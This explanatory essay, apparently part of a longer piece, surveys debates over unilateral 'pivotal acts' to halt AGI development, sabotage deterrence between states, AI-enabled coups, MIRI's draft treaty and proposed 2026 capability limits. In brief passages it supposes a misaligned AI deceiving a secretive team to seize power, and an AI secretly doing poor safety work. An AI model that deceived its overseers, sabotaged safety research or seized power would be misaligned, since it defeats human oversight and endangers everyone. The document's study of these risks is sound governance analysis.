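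Groups can be unbiased individually and still produce a biased result together. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered several groups that all want what is best for everyone and can each take some large step alone. Each group estimates the value of the step with some random error. If the step is harmful, most groups will hold back, but the one with the most optimistic estimate may go ahead. The more groups there are, the higher the most optimistic estimate is likely to be.

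If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good,

chance that at least one acts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This formula gives the earlier figure of 41% for five groups that each have a 10% chance of error. With ten such groups, the chance that at least one errs is 65%. The problem arises only if more than one developer could ever carry out a pivotal act. Yudkowsky expected five others to catch up with the leader within two years.

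The formula assumes the errors are independent. If every group relied on the same theory, they would all be right or wrong together, and the chance would be 10% however many groups there were. AGI developers hire from the same small pool of researchers and read the same papers, so their errors are probably correlated, and the true figure for five such groups is likely between 10% and 41%.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each group becomes less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the effect. They describe three ways of doing this:

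- The groups share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides.
- Each group asks what the act is worth if its own estimate is the most optimistic of all, and demands a larger expected benefit. In one version of their model, a group deciding alone should act on any estimate above 0, but the best threshold is 0.54 for two groups and 1 for four, where 1 is the size of a typical error.
- Each group keeps its own opinion but leaves the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. If the groups can't communicate, each acts only if it thinks a majority would approve.

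The choice of rule makes a large difference. The table shows the same five groups, assuming that each also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good act.

| Rule | A harmful act goes ahead | A good act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one group may act | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Majority voting prevents nearly all the mistakes and rarely blocks a good act, while requiring unanimity gives every group a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat a mistaken veto as the same curse in reverse, in which a single group's error blocks a good act. Majority voting helps less when the groups' errors are correlated, because groups that share a mistake will vote for it together.

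Another problem with a vote among AGI developers is that, if only the groups able to carry out a pivotal act could vote, it would exclude everyone who had decided against preparing one, as well as the billions of people the act might harm. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people cannot take a step only because they judged it a bad idea and never developed the means.

The early history of the atomic bomb is a warning about pivotal acts. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and told colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. A developer who launches an AGI because a careless rival is three months behind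 is reasoning as Rotblat did, and could also be wrong about the rival.

The record as a whole is less clear. *The Unilateralist's Curse* concedes that much of what is now considered progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better, or that past societies suppressed independent action so strongly that a push toward it helped. The objection to the principle is strongest for acts like Ellsberg's, which gave the public information and left it to decide what to do, and much weaker for an irreversible act that could kill a billion people.

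### States that sabotage each other

Critch wrote about companies, but states may react to the same fear with weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into dominance. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Even a state that controlled its AI perfectly would face this threat, because it would still endanger the survival of other states.

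A developer planning a pivotal act is making a clear bid for dominance, because its project could disable every other AI project. Its leaders might intend to give up power afterwards, but a foreign intelligence service could not verify that and would probably not rely on it. The project would therefore be in most danger just before it was ready, when a hostile government might attack it in the way its developer had planned to attack others. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers threats of sabotage a possible default and describes how they could escalate from hacking and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains.

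Critics doubt that the threats would work. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a later piece by one of the three, argues that the basic threat isn't credible because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without nuclear weapons. Iran's strikes in March 2026 showed that a state can knock out commercial data centres with conventional weapons, but those centres were in small neighbouring countries, and striking the territory of a nuclear power would be far more dangerous.

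Sabotage also has to come at the right time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to follow each other's progress than *Superintelligence Strategy* admits. Satellites can count data centres but cannot measure how capable the models inside are. According to MIRI, deterrence assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress and interrupt it early enough to prevent anything smarter. A secret pivotal project would be designed to defeat this monitoring, so its rivals would have to guess, and might attack a harmless project or miss the dangerous one.

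Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to the critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that states will probably threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so the useful task is to add measures that make the standoff stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also prefers deterrence to racing, because each side's fear of sabotage slows both down. But it warns that developers may protect their projects so well against hacking and covert sabotage that only missile strikes remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. A developer planning a pivotal act has a strong incentive to build that protection, and so would push its rivals towards missile strikes.

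### A few people with an obedient AI

A pivotal act also looks much like a coup. In April 2025 the research group Forethought published a study of how a few people could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and those people can refuse. AI that did their work would remove that check. Forethought identified three main dangers: AI workers that are loyal only to the head of a company or government, AI systems with secret loyalties that nobody else can detect, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

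A company preparing a unilateral pivotal act would deliberately come close to meeting this description. It would need an AI that obeys its operators, and it would keep the AI's best abilities to itself and hide what it was doing. Corrigibility, which MIRI wanted for good reason, also lets whoever controls the AI misuse it. The safeguards Forethought recommends include sharing powerful abilities among several parties, independent oversight and AI systems that refuse to help with a coup. A company that adopted them fully could not carry out a secret pivotal act, even a justified one. Defenders of pivotal acts would have to accept that limit or explain how to make an exception for saving the world that people with other aims could not exploit.

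Commenters on Critch's essay had already raised this danger. One predicted a desperate struggle over who would give the AI its orders, and thought the most ruthless people would probably win. The commenter argued that handing the AI to a government would only move the struggle, because someone unwise would eventually control it. A defender replied that almost every future looks bad but some are far worse than others, and that most of the good ones involve a project that aligns a dangerous AGI and uses it for a few limited tasks.

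A human attempt to take over may also make an AI takeover easier. A LessWrong commenter on AI-enabled coups argued that anyone who attempted one would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to seize power, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the operation and could not easily use other people to control it. The same applies to a small team that carries out a pivotal act in secret, since secrecy keeps out the independent experts most likely to notice that the AI is deceiving the team.

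### What AI companies say about decisive power

In 2022 Critch was relieved that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to accept the case for pivotal acts. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with and start helping another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to AGI first. One commenter on Critch's essay imagined a more general contract, in which every developer would stop on request once somebody had built the first AGI, and the AGI's creators would treat the others well in return. Promises like these address the fear Critch described, though OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies.

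Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is more explicit. It lists among the worst possible outcomes a takeover of the world by a group of people using AI, including Anthropic or its employees. It tells Claude never to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if Anthropic asks. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether the resulting power remains accountable and whether those involved are acting openly. A secret act against every rival laboratory would fail on all three counts. But the constitution covers the Claude models that Anthropic offers for general use, not every specialised model it trains, and Anthropic can change it.

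Companies are less wary of decisive power when their own country and its allies would hold it. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for strict controls on exports of AI chips to China. He wrote that the controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful AI, at least for a time, and that they might make this lead last because AI can help build better AI. He proposed no attack on anyone's hardware, and elected governments would impose the controls by law. But a plan can be frightening without including a pivotal act. A planner in Beijing who reads that a foreign company hopes for a lasting American advantage has the reason to race that Critch described, and the reason for sabotage that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts.

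## Could many actors achieve the same result together?

Critch objected to one company changing the world alone, but he still wanted the world to change course. In June 2022, two months after his essay on intentions, he published *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, which distinguishes the result from how people achieve it. A pivotal outcome is a change big enough to move humanity onto a safer path. One institution can bring it about through a pivotal act, or many institutions can each do part of the work in what Critch calls a pivotal process.

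### An immune system for the internet

Critch's example is an "AI immune system". The internet, including satellites and household gadgets, would become far more secure. A network of devices would also emit electromagnetic pulses, which wreck electronics, to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. Some companies might design and build the emitters, while each government installs them on its own territory. Critch admitted that the idea needed many more details, but asked readers to assume it would work so that they could discuss who should build it.

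Critch accepted Yudkowsky's argument that no weak pivotal act exists, but concluded that nobody should encourage a single actor to attempt a pivotal act, because any sufficient one takes a dangerous amount of power. A process can go ahead piece by piece without transforming the whole world at once, so it avoids much of the fear and hostile hiring he had warned about in April. He added that companies should worry about employees who are willing to attack other companies, because one of them might walk out with an AGI on a thumb drive and use it against their own employer. He thought a process was safer and more practical than an act, but he didn't predict that humanity would manage it.

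Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AIs had rewritten the world's software so that nothing could hack it. He also asked how the operators would monitor every computer, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he chose the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such plans are.

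He also called the operator a global dictatorship, which was unfair, since Critch had described several governments acting separately. But however many governments took part, they would still have to monitor the computers and deal with countries that refused.

A commenter who had spent a career on hardware and software systems thought Yudkowsky exaggerated the hacking problem, because engineers can build simple machines that run only fixed code and are very hard to attack. But a detector of rogue AI is harder to protect, since it has to read whatever traffic the AI sends. The commenter also thought that non-nuclear pulse weapons still need an explosive warhead, so the system would in effect launch missiles. If the rogue AI seemed to be in China or Russia, an American system would have to fire into a nuclear power's territory.

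False alarms would be a constant danger. If the system checked two billion computers once a day and wrongly flagged only one in a billion, it would still flag two innocent computers every day. The commenter suggested that people review each alarm before anything fires, but a slow review would give a real rogue AI time to copy itself elsewhere. Another participant pointed out that a detector has to change as AI changes, and that each software update gives an attacker a new way in.

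### Does sharing the work reduce the damage?

A pulse that destroys a hospital's equipment does the same harm whether one company or forty governments own the emitter. Sharing the work therefore doesn't reduce the intended damage or the side effects. It does more to limit the aftermath, because a government that installed its own emitters has little reason to retaliate when they fire. It also reduces the harm from failed alignment, if people can build the system without a powerful AI, and partly addresses the lack of consent, at least for the governments that join. Most of the objection still applies to countries that refuse, since the participating governments must either coerce them or leave a gap in the system.

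Bensinger thought Critch had blurred two meanings of "safer". A policy can be less likely to cause a disaster directly but still leave one more likely to happen. His example was the FDA's ban on COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, which prevented harm from faulty tests but allowed much greater harm from the virus. He feared that extra steps and participants would slow the most careful AGI project until a careless one overtook it. He also expected long chains of institutions to obscure which step saves the world, making mistakes in the plan harder to spot.

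Bensinger welcomed pivotal processes as an addition to the discussion but opposed treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that even someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should want people to have thought about it beforehand. His main opponent in the thread replied that the concept of a pivotal act leaves out many small changes that could add up, such as persuading another 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If the future is saved, Bensinger thought there was a 2–5% chance that pivotal processes would be what saved it, and his opponent gave planned pivotal acts about the same chance.

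Another commenter thought the argument would not progress without a real proposal. The commenter wrote that everyone can see why a world is safe from AGI if nobody else has the hardware for it, but that nobody had offered an equally concrete process. MIRI itself later proposed one.

### Viruses, bombs and treaties

Much of the doubt about shared action comes from governments' failure to ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned first, since doing so should be vastly simpler than giving humanity an off switch for AI. Wentworth noted that governments still haven't banned it despite having plenty of regulatory ideas and frightening results, and asked why a frightening demonstration of AI should lead them to act together. He considered AI the harder case, because everyone knows what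 a plague looks like and no huge industry profits from making viruses deadlier.

The United States paused federal funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017 and ordered new restrictions in 2025, but no treaty bans it worldwide. One commenter thought governments had reason to treat AI differently, because an AI able to overthrow a government threatens the state itself, whereas a virus mostly threatens individuals. Another replied that COVID-19 had badly strained both the United States and China.

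Arms control offers better precedents. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed them in a 2021 conversation with Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the risks of AI. Yudkowsky said that treaties on biological weapons had failed. Shulman replied that the great powers didn't care much about these weapons, so they signed without providing for verification, and that the treaty also allowed "defensive" research that was about as bad as the offensive kind. He said they did provide for verification of nuclear and chemical weapons, and it worked. In his view, the equivalent failure for AI would be for everyone to sign a pleasant statement of safety principles and then build AGI anyway, which Yudkowsky found incredibly plausible.

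Ngo imagined Yudkowsky in the 1930s predicting that within thirty years of the first atomic bomb, people would be able to build one in their back yard. He admitted he couldn't have refuted this at the time. Governments found ways to control the bomb only once they understood how it was made, and Ngo hoped the details of AI development would offer similar ways to control AI. He still expected AI to be harder to control because it is so much more useful.

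Yudkowsky replied that governments don't necessarily have more ways to control a technology when it is complicated. Nuclear weapons were manageable partly because many countries lack uranium and few could build good centrifuges. He said he would be much more cheerful about great powers controlling AGI if more powerful AGI brought no extra wealth, better software could not replace hardware, and everyone knew which level of ability would destroy the world. He agreed that the narrow supply chain for AI chips might help. Ngo cited an estimate that software had become 44 times as efficient over seven years. Yudkowsky thought governments could cope with that if AGI resembled nuclear weapons in the other respects, but he worried that a new method might eventually force them to control individual GPUs.

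The precedents suggest that a treaty with inspectors would work better than a declaration of principles. They also suggest that governments accept inspectors only when they fear a weapon more than they want it, which isn't yet true of AI.

### MIRI changes course

Until about 2023, MIRI had much more hope for using aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI than for any international agreement. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* reported that public communication and policy had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time.

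MIRI's leaders concluded in 2020 that the research programme they began in 2017 had largely failed. Then GPT-4 turned out more capable than some of them expected, and politicians and the public took warnings of extinction more seriously than the leaders had predicted. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but thought every other plan it knew of was even less likely to succeed.

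This reverses the ranking that Wentworth defended in 2022, when he thought a unilateral act was far more likely to succeed than joint action by governments. MIRI's ranking changed largely because the unilateral route came to look worse. The plan's purpose hardly changed, since a treaty would end the acute risk period just as a task AGI was supposed to. Soares and Yudkowsky hoped people would use the time to enhance human intelligence, so that smarter researchers could work on alignment.

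The two of them presented the case to a wide readership in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the book's central thesis remains unproven because it depends on several open questions. That matters for the treaty because governments would have to make great sacrifices based on the thesis.

### What the treaty would forbid

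The book's website includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would create an international agency open to all countries. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who work at MIRI, published a revised version as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It starts with only the United States and China, which must agree on every decision, and other countries join later. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives limits based on the number of arithmetical operations that a developer uses to train a model:

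| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free of oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed if inspectors approve; they can pause it |
| More than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for narrow uses such as medicine |
| More than 10²³ further operations on an existing model | Forbidden |

The ceiling is well below current practice. By 2025 developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ operations.

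Inspectors can't watch every computer, so the treaty concentrates on chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. By the draft's estimate, 16 such chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would need about two years to reach the forbidden 10²⁴. A small hidden cluster therefore isn't much of a threat.

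That is true only if software doesn't improve. If software became 44 times as efficient, as in Ngo's example, the same 16 chips could match a two-year training run in about 17 days. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading training over many sites. This is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a new method can fit in a short document. The website's draft relies on intelligence services and on whistleblowers, to whom member states would offer asylum. It also lets the agency demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours.

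MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all this at once. In its suggested sequence, the United States and China first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure. Each then tracks its own chips and tells the other about major training runs in advance. They negotiate binding limits only later. This is close to what Critch meant by a process, although the two countries would have to coerce anyone who refused to join.

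### When the signatories may use force

If a member state has credible evidence that a country or group is trying to build superintelligence, the treaty lets it act against them, whether or not they have signed. Sanctions, asset freezes and an appeal to the UN Security Council come first, except in emergencies. After that, the member may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. It must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a government.

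Under the website's draft, members must minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". Arbital's definition of a pivotal act offers less protection than this, but the draft sets no upper limit on harm, and the attacker decides what the mission requires. Another clause, meant to make inspection easier, might protect civilians more. Under it, countries should avoid keeping AI chips in the same buildings as other computers. After the strikes on Amazon's data centres in March 2026, banks and payment services failed because they shared buildings with everything else. If AI chips had their own buildings, a strike would cut off far fewer people from such services.

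The draft's notes acknowledge that gathering chips in a few places makes them easier to bomb. Under a 2015 deal, Iran agreed to keep its working uranium centrifuges at two sites, and Israel and the United States struck both in June 2025. The notes discuss keeping data centres away from cities, but the treaty doesn't require this, partly because so many are already near cities.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky asked governments to treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (April 2026), he distinguished lawful force from violence by individuals because lawful force comes from a known source under published rules, so people can predict and avoid it. He added that attacks by individuals wouldn't work anyway. If somebody ruins one AI company, others buy the chips it would have bought,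 and an AI in an Icelandic data centre can kill people everywhere as easily as one in California. His case for a pivotal act is consistent with this argument because it assumed an AI able to stop every project at once.

He considers a case in which North Korea, with about fifty nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds a secret data centre. In his view, the United States and China should say plainly how frightened they are, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if North Korea won't close it. He doesn't think North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, because it would know the consequences. He wants the threat stated bluntly because leaders have started wars after misreading polite warnings, as he thinks Hitler did when Britain warned him over Poland.

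He may be right about North Korea, but if a strike carried even a 1% risk of a war that killed a billion people, the expected death toll would be ten million. To save more lives than that on average, destroying the data centre would have to lower the risk of extinction by at least 0.12 percentage points. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of AI will think that destroying a secret project's data centre easily meets this threshold, but the country under attack will probably disagree.

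The treaty is also partly exposed to the unilateralist's curse, because a single member may strike on its own judgement and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. The website's draft sets deadlines of hours and days for settling disputes, in the hope that members will wait for a ruling. In the revised version the United States and China each have a veto, so presumably neither could get a ruling against the other. A strike by one on the other would then be an ordinary act of war between nuclear powers, regardless of the treaty's terms.

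### Would it hold?

A critic on LessWrong agreed with Yudkowsky about violence by individuals but thought the treaty would fail. North Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb anyway, and the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons after promising to stop. The critic feared that careful companies would obey an AI treaty while authoritarian governments cheated, which could leave the worst people in the lead. The critic also thought nuclear rivals held back because both expected to lose a war, whereas many leaders expect the first country with superintelligence to win.

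One reply was that North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 21 years after signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the treaty may have delayed it. Leaders could also come to believe that nobody wins a race to superintelligence. MIRI argues this, because a superintelligence that its makers can't control would kill them too. If governments believed it, cheating on an AI treaty would look much less attractive. But they would have to believe it before there was proof, and a few governments that didn't would be enough to undermine the treaty.

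Other critics accept that the world should slow down but object to stopping. One of them had taken part in exercises that simulated a long halt, and reported that the halt often broke down. The critic wanted to keep building more capable AI, up to the limit of what people can control, and to use it for alignment research. A defender of the treaty answered that researchers who needed more computing power could ask the international body for it. The remaining disagreement is whether an AI good enough to do the hard parts of alignment would already be too dangerous to use.

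### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith bets that it would not. His *AI for AI safety* (March 2025) describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to make the world much safer but can't yet disempower humanity, given the precautions people take. During that time, people would use AI workers to measure how dangerous AI is, restrain its development where necessary, and find ways to make it safe. Carlsmith says in his next essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, that people should try extremely hard to do this.

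This resembles the weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky says can't exist, but it is less demanding because no single AI has to stop every rival. One AI might find a flaw in a training method, another might help inspectors check what a foreign data centre is doing, and each success would make the next stage of AI safer to use. The collateral damage would be small, since most of the work is research that nobody has reason to resist.

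Carlsmith doubts the sweet spot will last long, and isn't sure it exists. People may fail to get good safety work out of an AI, or fail to recognise bad work. An AI with aims of its own might sincerely help make AI more capable while secretly doing poor work on safety. Another critic sees no reason why AI would speed up safety research more than everything else, since companies earn far more from capable products. If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the danger only arrives sooner.

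His plan therefore depends on somebody stopping developers from racing through the sweet spot. It fits rather well with a treaty, because a halt would give people longer to use the AI they have, and AI might provide better ways to verify the halt. One LessWrong commenter argued that a moratorium enforced with today's tools would probably end before researchers had solved alignment, and that AI could supply the missing tools.

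### Proposed limits in late 2026

AI companies have begun to discuss collective limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

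They suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely next words, so a lower figure means a better model.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practising tasks and receiving rewards. That training can make a model much better at long projects without making it better at predicting text.

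Kaplan's figures also bear on MIRI's treaty. He wrote that most of the recent growth in ability came from better algorithms, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The treaty's ceiling is 10²⁴, so it would stop training at the frontier for now. But if algorithms matter this much, the ceiling would have to keep falling, and the treaty would have to rely mainly on its ban on research to limit further progress.

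A voluntary agreement among companies would have the weakness Shulman described, because nobody could enforce it against a company that ignored it. Laws could provide that enforcement. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals before the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what Altman and Brockman proposed, because it would let the government limit how fast AI abilities grow.

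Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so they would begin around the middle of 2028 even if Congress passed it immediately. An American law can't stop a laboratory in China from training a model, and Chinese companies already make the best open-weight models. To restrict Chinese laboratories, the United States would need an agreement with China. Under MIRI's plan, the two countries would spend several stages building trust before negotiating one.
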